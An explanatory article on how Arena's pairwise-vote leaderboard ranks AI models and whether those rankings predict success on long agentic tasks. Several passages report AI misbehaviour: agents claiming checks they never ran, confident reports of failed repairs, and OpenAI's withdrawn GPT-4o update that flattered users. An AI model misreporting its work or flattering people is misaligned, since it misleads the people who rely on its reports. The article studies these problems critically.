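# Human preference votes as a measure of AI capability on agentic and long-horizon tasks

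## Preference leaderboards, agents and the question of validity

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The largest, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

A vote on that leaderboard compares two chat answers. People now also give the same models longer jobs, in which a model operates software on its own and returns finished work. How strongly a high place on the leaderboard suggests that a model will do those jobs well depends on what the votes measure.

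### How a battle works

Arena calls each comparison a battle. A visitor types their own prompt, since the site suggests none. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, with the models' names hidden. A visitor who cannot decide after the first pair of answers can keep chatting with both models. The visitor can vote that the first answer is better, the second is better, the two tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the names immediately after the vote and draws two new models for the next prompt, even within the same chat, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

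The anonymity keeps people from voting for a famous name. Visitors can also compare two models by name, but Arena leaves those votes out of the ranking. Some models in battles have codenames because developers submit unreleased versions to see how the public responds to them.

The platform's founders deliberately asked voters to choose between two answers instead of marking each out of ten. In *Chatbot Arena*, their account of the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reasoned that thousands of strangers would never apply the same grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of wins and losses, then converts the choices into one strength score per competitor.

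Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 of these votes from April to July 2025. Voters preferred the first answer in 35.8% of the battles and the second in 36.7%, and they called a tie or rejected both in the remaining 27.5%. About 30% of the prompts dealt with programming and AI, far more than one would expect from the general public. The rest covered mathematics, fiction, cooking, travel and many other topics. More than a thousand prompts were just greetings, such as "hi there". The two replies to these often hardly differed, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, which adds noise to the ranking.

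### From student project to company

The founders began collecting votes in April 2023. By January 2024 they had about 240,000, from some 90,000 people. The project first belonged to LMSYS, a research collective that also built the Vicuna language model. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a separate website, where the project took the name LMArena. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica turned it into a company in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), and in January 2026 the company shortened its name to Arena. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

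Arena's total traffic, which includes votes on images, video, web pages and search as well as text, is much larger than the text leaderboard suggests. Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, counted more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by June 2026, with over 10 million visitors a month. The title refers to annualised revenue, which comes from selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories, so some of Arena's customers make the models it ranks.

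### Why the founders chose votes

Most tests of language models in 2023 used a fixed list of questions with known answers. Such tests are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them. One fault Chiang and colleagues saw in them is that a published list tends to end up in the training data for later models, which can then score well by recall. This concern was justified by later events. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) recounts that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software faults, in February 2026. OpenAI's audit had found, among other defects, that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions without working them out.

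The other fault is limited coverage. A cover letter or a travel plan has no answer key, and for many complex requests nobody can write one. Votes avoid both problems because visitors keep supplying new prompts and judge the answers to their own questions.

This only works if the voters judge well, so the founders compared their votes with experts' judgments. They randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then at the top of the leaderboard, had faced one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were Berkeley graduate students, read the answers without knowing which model had written which, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The crowd's vote matched an individual expert's 73% to 83% of the time. The two experts agreed with each other in 79% of the battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% of those against Llama.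 Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and judged the crowd's votes to be of decent quality.

The agreement percentages overstate how well the crowd matched the experts, because the pairings were lopsided. GPT-4-Turbo won 76.3% to 81.2% of these battles by the crowd's votes and 82.5% to 89.4% by the experts'. Ignoring ties, a crowd voter and an expert who picked GPT-4-Turbo at those rates, but otherwise at random, would agree on roughly 67% to 75% of the battles. The crowd's actual agreement with the experts was at most about twelve percentage points above that baseline, and for one expert on the Llama battles it was no higher than the baseline.

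The answers were also short, averaging 269 tokens, or about 200 words, in the founders' data, and a typical conversation had little more than one exchange. A diligent student can check an answer of that length in five minutes. Chiang and colleagues warned that their voters were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, and that prompts from a chat page might misrepresent specialised or commercial use. They said they planned to add a section for agents.

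### An agent and a billing fault

Suppose a company's billing software charges some customers twice when they change plans mid-month, and an employee asks an AI to find and fix the fault. A chatbot without tools can reply with advice or with code for the employee to try. An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or a file system. It can open the billing code, search for the function that calculates charges, reproduce the double charge on a test account, edit the function and run the company's tests. After each step, it reads the result and decides what to do next.

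The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the commands in that text, returns the results and gives the model instructions and memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. In September 2026, Arena tried 21 combinations of model and harness on coding work and found that the choice of harness could change the cost considerably at similar rates of success.

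A run is one complete attempt at the repair, including the record of actions and results. A model's output varies between attempts, so the same agent may fix the fault in one run and miss it in the next. Evaluators therefore need several runs of each task.

The end state is what the agent leaves behind, which here means the changed code, the company's test results and any invoices the agent has corrected. It is separate from the closing message, in which the agent reports that it has found and repaired the fault. In Anthropic's example, an agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. When Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions in October 2026, the failures included agents that claimed checks they had never performed.

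A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours or days. The billing repair becomes one if the double charge arises from three programs that exchange data and the agent must also work out a refund for every affected customer. An early mistake spoils the later steps. If the agent misreads which program issues the second charge, it may write a well-written correction in the wrong place, test it there and calculate the refunds from it. Small differences in reliability per step therefore become large differences over the whole task. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, and never recovers from a slip, completes about 61% of its runs without error, compared with about 36% for an agent that is right 98% of the time. Someone comparing single answers from the two agents would struggle to see any difference.

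### What validity means

Validity is the degree to which a score supports a particular claim, so the same score can be valid for one claim and not for another. Arena presents its text leaderboard as showing which model is best at "everyday chat", and it ranks agents on a separate leaderboard with a method that isn't based on pairwise votes. A company that uses the text leaderboard to pick a model for its billing repairs is assuming that the ranking also applies to that work, which requires separate evidence.

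Investigators can check whether the score reflects the intended ability and little else. If the ability is repairing software, a model should not rise in the ranking because it writes a friendlier report about the same repair. Jung and colleagues ran a comparable check on mathematics prompts from Arena. They used two language models to mark the answers and kept the 2,143 battles on which both markers agreed. In 23% of these battles only one answer was right, and voters chose it 74% of the time. In another 67% of the battles both answers were right, and voters still named a winner in 56% of those. Correctness mattered a good deal to voters, but other qualities also affected their choices, even on questions with a definite solution.

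A sound score should also agree with other measures of the same ability. One could compare a ranking of a dozen models by votes with a ranking by the share of billing faults they repair. The founders' comparison of voters with experts was a check of this kind, although it concerned chat answers. Such checks are only as informative as the other measure, however. Agreement with a test whose solutions have leaked would prove little, and disagreement might result from a flaw in the test.

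The remaining evidence, and the hardest to get, is whether the score predicts results in use. For the billing company, those results are fewer wrong invoices in the following months and fewer hours spent by engineers redoing the agent's work. Collecting this evidence takes time and access to a real business, and many things besides the model affect the outcome, but it comes closest to what a buyer wants to know.

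### Two positions

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in their slides presenting *Chatbot Arena* at a machine-learning conference in 2024. The slides do not argue for this, but one argument is that people use a model because they want something, and whoever wrote the prompt usually knows best what that was. A fixed test covers only what its designer thought of. Arena adds that its voters are unpaid, take part out of interest and use their own prompts, and that they include specialists whom data-labelling firms could not hire. On this view, the engineer with the billing fault is the right judge of the repair because the engineer has to deal with the result.

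Landgrebe and Smith disagree, suggesting that such rankings show how persuasive a model's answers are to ordinary users with ordinary questions, and not how well the model does long work with real consequences. They are best known for arguing that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, but their remark about leaderboards does not depend on that thesis and is worth considering separately.

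Landgrebe and Smith offer little support for this claim. They cite an audit of Arena, which found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result, and that the site had shown closed commercial models more often than open ones. These practices gave some developers more data about Arena's voters and a better chance to fit their models to those voters. That is a good reason to distrust small gaps in the ranking, but it does not establish that persuasion decides the votes or that the ranking breaks down on long tasks. They offer no data on either point, and they state their conclusion in one sentence, hedged with "it seems".

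Arena's leaders no longer rely on user satisfaction alone. When Angelopoulos promoted the agent leaderboard in June 2026, the selling point was "objective task completion", a standard that an agent can fail even when its user is satisfied.

The disagreement is clearest when an engineer receives a clear, confident report of a billing repair that did not work. If satisfaction is the measure, the run counts as a success until the next invoices go out. If such cases are rare, or if voters usually catch them, ranking models by votes will give much the same order as ranking them by end states. The rankings will diverge if the cases are common and some models produce many more of them than others.

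## How votes become a ranking

To rank its models, Arena has to combine millions of votes into one number per model. The share of battles won would be misleading, because a model that mostly faced weak opponents would look strong. Many pairs of models have also never been compared directly, since Arena retired one before the other existed.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Chiang and colleagues dealt with both problems by using the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the probability that a voter prefers A's answer is

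P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is the constant 2.718. Two equal strengths give 50%. If A is stronger by 1, A should win 73% of the battles.

Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so Arena estimates them by maximum likelihood. For any set of strengths, the formula gives a probability for each recorded vote, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole record. A computer adjusts the strengths until that product is as large as possible. At that point, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

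The formula can't represent ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena therefore counts a tie as one win for each model, and a clear result as two wins for the preferred model. The original ranking code also treated "both are bad" as a tie, so two excellent answers and two useless ones had the same effect on the scores.

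Arena then multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, a step that Arena calls "purely cosmetic". The strengths at this stage are in powers of ten instead of powers of e. A lead of d points therefore means

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which gives 64% for a 100-point lead, 76% for 200 points and 91% for 400. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, Arena finally shifted every score by the same amount so that one reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, stood at 1,114.

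### An example with three models

Suppose that three models have met in 320 battles, without ties:

| Pairing | Battles | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| A against C | 20 | 14 | 6 |

B has the highest win rate, at 67% (200 of 300 battles), while A has 62% (74 of 120). But B won most of its battles against C, the weakest of the three, and usually lost to A. With B fixed at 1,000 points, the maximum-likelihood fit puts A at 1,051 and C at 773, so A ranks first.

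These scores predict that A wins 57% of its battles with B and 83% with C, and that B wins 79% with C. The recorded shares were 60%, 70% and 80%. The scores can't match all three shares because only two of the gaps between them are independent. The largest mismatch is between A and C, which had only 20 battles, so those battles have little influence on the result.

That influence depends on how Arena weights battles. Some models have far fewer votes than others because they are new or because Arena has retired them. Since July 2025, Arena has compensated by giving less weight to common kinds of battles. If each pairing in the table counts equally, the same votes give A a lead over B of 25 points instead of 51, because A's weak results against C now count as much as the results of any other pairing.

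### What the score leaves out

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 200 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1,500 by itself does not measure quality.

Suppose engineers compare two agents' repairs of the billing fault, and 64% prefer agent A's. A then leads by 100 points. The lead would be the same whether both repairs worked and A's code was tidier, or both failed and A's report was clearer. An engineer who noticed that both repairs had failed could vote "both are bad", but if that vote counts as a tie, it only moves the two scores closer together.

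Giving each model a single strength also hides disagreement among voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six models, a to f. In one imagined population, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. Model a wins 60% of its votes against every rival and comes first, although 40% of people like it least. The paper's second population produces identical results in every pairing, and therefore the same ranking, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The top three models include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of people like least.

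Experiments based partly on Arena's votes suggested that its ranking can leave out sizeable groups. If people who need long, multi-step work are a minority with different preferences, a general ranking could serve them badly even when everyone votes honestly and carefully.

### How many votes a small lead needs

Another set of visitors would have produced slightly different scores. Arena therefore reports a 95% confidence interval for each score, which shows how much the score could plausibly have varied by chance in the votes. Until July 2025, Arena calculated these intervals by refitting the scores on many random samples of the votes. It now uses a formula that gives almost the same result much faster.

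LMArena's open-source ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes an example based on about 140,000 votes from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first with 1,124 points and an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. Grok 4 was third with 1,093, but its interval ran from 1,078 to 1,108 and overlapped those of several lower-ranked models. Because of such overlaps, Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. The best is the rank the model would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and all the others were at the bottom of theirs, and the worst is its rank in the opposite case. Among the ten models in the example, Grok 4 could have been anywhere from second to eighth.

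Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of votes that a direct comparison needs. Let δ be the distance between the better model's share of decisive votes and 50%, where a decisive vote is one that names a winner. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, one needs about 2.63/δ² decisive votes. If a model wins 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the answer is 731 votes. Halving the difference quadruples the number. In Arena points, the rule works out as follows:

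| Lead in Arena points | Expected share of votes | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 130 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 510 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 3,200 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 12,700 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 51,000 |

Arena needs somewhat fewer direct battles between two models because its fit also uses their results against other models. But it lists a model after as few as 1,000 votes in total, which is too few to distinguish a 10-point lead from chance.

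Close pairs of models are common. Lee found that 17.6% of Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes split those votes 60–40 or more evenly. On BigCodeArena, where people can run the code before they vote, 41% of pairs were that close. An inconclusive comparison therefore often has too few votes, and does not show that the models are equal. Lee also proved that when a small difference is spread over all kinds of prompts, redistributing votes among the prompts can't help much. Concentrating votes on certain prompts helps much only if a few kinds of prompts account for most of the difference.

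More votes narrow the interval around the estimate of what voters prefer, but they don't correct mistakes that voters share. If most voters fall for the same false claim, collecting more votes measures their preference for it more precisely.

### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues tested the ranking more harshly than a confidence interval does, by looking for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and repeated the whole fit to check that the order had changed.

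Removing just two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, one of these GPT-4 versions lost to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a loss to such a weak opponent is so improbable that it lowers the stronger model's score far more than a loss to a close rival does.

Other leaderboards were less fragile, though most were still sensitive to a small share of votes. Changing the leader took 18 of 10,501 votes on a web-development leaderboard and 61 of 24,469 on a search leaderboard. On MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, it took 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%. But MT-Bench compared only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

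The two votes were the ones whose removal would affect the ranking most, and removing two at random would almost never matter. A ranking of professional basketball teams was similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change which team came first. The finding is a strong reason to ignore a narrow lead at the top, but little reason to doubt the order of models 100 points apart. Manipulation is a separate risk. Coordinated voters can shift the top of a ranking, and Arena filters out voters with statistically anomalous patterns.

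### Voters have become harder to please

Arena pools votes from different years, but voters may not judge as they used to. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It kept only battles between models that had not changed, such as dated versions and models with published weights, so any change in the verdicts on a pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

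For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, with an estimated change of 0.00 points a month and a standard error of 0.13.

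Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how a voter decides. Each voter has a threshold for an acceptable answer, rejects both answers if neither reaches it, and otherwise picks the better one. When the threshold rises, more battles end in rejection, but voters compare the two answers directly, so they don't need the threshold to see which is better.

The voters themselves did seem to change. Among 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, votes from the same identifier became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The rise persisted after adjustments for language, difficulty and type of prompt, and it continued between changes to the website. However, the identifiers come from network addresses, which several people can share. The data also contained labels for the prompts but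 not their text, so the adjustments may have missed some increase in difficulty.

An average model from August 2024 would be expected to win 78% of battles against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. Over the same period, the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, going from 19.4% to 20.6%, so it did not reflect the models' improvement.

Relative verdicts from different months can go into one ranking with some confidence, but absolute verdicts need a correction. Chen and colleagues used other unchanged models to measure how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that amount, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company deciding whether to trust an agent with its invoices needs an absolute verdict, which the Arena score doesn't provide, however stable the ranking is.

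### Corrections for position and maker

Votes can also contain a bias that doesn't average out. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and on 12 May it started counting these votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

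The left-hand advantage was not obvious in ordinary battles, where the first and second answers had won almost equally often in 2025. The other bias may arise because models from the same company write alike, so the new answer fits better with what came before.

Arena corrected both biases by extending the formula. For these battles, the formula adds a bonus to the strength of the model on the left. It does the same for a model from the same maker as the one that wrote the earlier turns. Arena estimates the bonuses together with the strengths but leaves the bonuses out of the published scores. For example, if the left-side bonus is 10 points, two equal models should split the votes 51.4 to 48.6, so that surplus doesn't raise the left model's score. Arena adjusts for answer length and formatting in the same way.

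This works well for a bias that someone has noticed and can record for every battle, but it can't remove one that depends on facts missing from the data, such as whether the voter could check the answer.

### Votes predicted by a model

A new model has to wait days for enough votes. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional score in under an hour. AutoEval uses a reward model, which is trained on millions of past votes to score each answer by how much people would like it.

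AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from recent battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt, and AutoEval converts the difference in scores into the probability that a person would prefer the new model's answer. Arena then feeds these predicted votes into its usual fit, together with real votes on the other models. It labels the result as an AutoEval score and updates it once enough people have voted.

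Arena tested AutoEval by training it on votes up to the end of April 2026 and scoring models released later. The resulting order had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the order from live votes. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and always when the gap exceeded 15 points.

A reward model trained on Arena votes convincingly predicts what voters will prefer, but it doesn't provide separate evidence that the preferred model is better at a task. If voters tend to reward confident reports of failed repairs, the reward model will probably reward them too. Arena also has to keep retraining it because what users consider a good answer changes.

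### Private testing and the luck of the draw

If a developer tests several codenamed models on Arena and publishes only the one that scores highest, that score may be too high even if every vote was honest.

If a company has 27 equally good variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,300, their measured scores will still differ because of random noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 scores is expected to be about two standard deviations above the true score. A company that publishes the highest-scoring variant would therefore report around 1,320 points, 20 too many. The expected excess would be about 6 points with two variants, 15 with ten and 22 with fifty.

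The surplus depends heavily on the number of votes. Against well-matched opponents, the noise in points is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of decisive votes, which is about 10 points with 1,200 votes and about 6 with 3,000.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the audit that Landgrebe and Smith cite, found private testing on this scale. It examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on the image leaderboard. According to the paper's conference abstract, the one model that became public after those 27 tests reached second place.

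Singh and colleagues submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena battle data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In the paper's experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

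Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort a Bradley–Terry ranking. If visitors ask for more code after a model is removed, its score still reflects the older prompts, while newer models' scores depend more on code. In an extreme case, no chain of comparisons connects two groups of models, so the votes can't be used to estimate the gap between them.

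### Arena's reply and what remains disputed

Arena promised to mark retired models clearly but rejected several of the findings. The sharpest disagreement was about how much private testing can raise a score. Singh and colleagues first estimated the gain at about 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on their simulation, Arena objected that they had drawn scores at random with an arbitrary spread, and that this spread determined the result. The revised paper describes simulating battles and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to them. It estimates a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although its summary still gives the older figure.

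Arena's simulation with identical variants produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The approximation above gives 14, so Arena's figure is plausible for equally good variants. A gain of 50 points requires real differences in how much voters like the variants.

The two sides also interpret the duplicate submission differently. As Arena pointed out, the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who is allowed to publish only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

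Singh and colleagues and Arena report similar shares for open models when both fully open-source and open-weight models are counted. Arena objected to the figure of 8.8% because its own count was 40.9%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' total to about 39%. Arena also explained that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and its weighting is meant to keep this from biasing the scores. The leading companies still receive more data. It is unknown how much that helps them on Arena itself because, as Arena noted, the training experiment used an automated test with 500 prompts and no human votes.

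They also disagree on whether the rules were fair. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested nine models in 2025. Singh and colleagues had found no private tests by academic labs and believed that only some developers knew of the option. At a conference in late 2025, they still presented private testing, unequal data, the risk of overfitting and model retirement as their four findings.

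Arena's main defence is to require new votes after a model is released. Under the current policy, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each private variant has its own label, and a released model's score is preliminary until enough people have voted since the release. If only the new votes count, the surplus due to luck disappears. If the earlier votes still count, a 20-point surplus falls to about 10 once there are as many new votes as old ones, and it keeps shrinking as more arrive. Either way, the problem mostly affects the first weeks after release, when a launch gets the most attention.

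When variants really differ, a company with 27 of them can pick the one that voters like most, and new votes after the release won't remove its advantage. Arena considers this a service, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues fear that developers will adapt to Arena instead of improving their models in general. If voters like the chosen variant for its more accurate answers, the choice may also help someone who has to repair a billing fault, but a higher score earned by tone has no bearing on the repair.

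## How length, formatting and tone affect votes

An answer can win a battle because it is longer, neater or friendlier. Arena stores the text of every answer, so it can measure length and layout, estimate how much they affect votes and remove that effect from the scores. It calls this adjustment style control.

### The style-control formula

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) set out to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. LMSYS suspected presentation and chose four features of an answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it computed a normalised difference between the two answers in a battle:

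d = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Here f_A and f_B are the two answers' values, such as their lengths. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, whereas answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled each d so that one unit equals one standard deviation across all battles. With z for the rescaled difference, the Bradley–Terry formula gains one term per feature:

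P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

Each g measures how strongly its feature affects the votes. If every g is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The published scores leave out these terms and the bonuses for position and maker. An adjusted score therefore predicts how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and layout.

LMSYS published a coefficient of 0.249 for length. If models A and B are equally strong and A's answer is longer by one standard deviation, A should win 1 / (1 + e^−0.249) of the votes, or 56%. Multiplying a coefficient by 400 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10 converts it to Arena points, so the length coefficient is worth about 43 points. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, worth 3 to 5 points each. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists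 rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

An effect of 43 points is large on a leaderboard where many adjacent models are less than 10 points apart. GPT-4o-mini, xAI's Grok-2-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tied for sixth before style control. With it, GPT-4o-mini fell to eleventh and Grok-2-mini to eighteenth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth, and the leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

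*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control became the default view of Arena's leaderboard in May 2025. That August, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently and returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary formula.

### Useful length and unmeasured charm

The length coefficient comes from comparing battles in which a model wrote more than usual, relative to its opponent, with battles in which it wrote less. If the model wins more often when it writes more, the coefficient is positive. But a longer answer may win because its content is better. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The fit then attributes the value of the steps to length and subtracts it from the score of every model that usually writes at length.

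Suppose two chatbots advise the engineer on the billing fault. One supplies a corrected function, and the other supplies the same function with a test and a warning that some customers need refunds. If the second chatbot's answers are one standard deviation longer and win 56% of such battles, style control rates the two chatbots as equal. This removes credit for the test and the warning, though it would be the right result if the extra text were padding.

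The adjustment can also be too small. The formula has one length coefficient for all prompts, so it averages the preferences of people who want a full explanation and people who want one line. A model that pads its answers where voters like padding loses only the average amount. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it wanted to run randomised trials. A trial could separate the effects of length and content by showing voters the same content in a longer and a shorter form.

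Style control also misses the effect of features it doesn't measure. Opening with praise for the user's question adds only a few tokens to an answer, and stating a guess as a fact adds no length. If voters like flattery, confidence or jokes, the benefit stays in the adjusted score. A developer who wants a higher rank then has a reason to train for these qualities.

In April 2025, LMArena tried to cover some of this gap in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added two things to the formula: the number of emojis in each answer and a tone label, from "very negative" to "very positive", assigned by a Google model. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena suggested that this happened when users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun.

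The estimated effects were much smaller once the fit also accounted for length, formatting and the strength of each model. The coefficient was 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0258 for a neutral one, compared with 0.2381 for length. Emojis made almost no difference. Most of the 64% therefore probably came from other differences, such as stronger models writing more cheerfully. Even so, when LMArena adjusted for style and tone together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena planned to extend the tone adjustment to every leaderboard category. RSI Arena modelled its style control on LMArena's in October 2026 but used only the original four features.

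### The Llama 4 Maverick variant

The experimental Maverick had already caused a dispute. Meta's launch announcement of 5 April, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model, but developers who downloaded Maverick received a different version. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private tests by Meta before the launch.

Within days, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles, promised to add the downloadable version and changed its rules. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that Meta had not broken an explicit ban on customised models. The variant's full name also included the word "Experimental".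 Meta explained that it tries out many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

In the published battles, the Llama 4 variant wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It ranked second, or fifth with style control, while the downloadable version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models in that part of the ranking were only a few points apart, so the thirty-place gap may reflect a modest difference in score.

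Style control moved the variant three places, far less than the gap between it and the released model. Either voters liked qualities that the four features don't capture, or the variant also gave better answers. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the ranks. They do show that a developer can change a model's position considerably by tuning it for voters, so a company choosing a model for its billing repairs needs to know which version earned the score.

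### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

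User approval contributed to this at two stages. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that score well on several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI also gave the model to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

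By Sunday, 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

This account is OpenAI's own, and the company changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model also did well on OpenAI's automated tests, because none of them measured sycophancy before release. User feedback helped reveal the problem after the full release. Still, real users in a preference test favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days, and the people who noticed something beforehand were experts judging its behaviour.

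The same tendency could spoil delegated work. If the engineer wrongly suspects the payment provider of causing the double charges, a sycophantic agent may agree and start changing the wrong program. The engineer would probably rate the agent's first reply highly.

### Ten chat models trained by agents

RSI Arena studied more systematically what happens when developers train on votes, because it also measured the same models on benchmarks. In late September 2026, Huang and colleagues gave ten leading AI models, working as agents, the same NVIDIA base model, which could continue a text but had not learned to behave as an assistant. Each agent had to turn it into a good assistant. The agents had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 each for their own model calls. They chose the training data and wrote the code themselves.

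People at a language-modelling conference and online then compared the resulting chat models in battles like Arena's. From the third day, the battles also included NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's assistant made from the same base model. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed checks such as whether the voter had time to read both answers. The ratings used the 795 of these from battles without web search.

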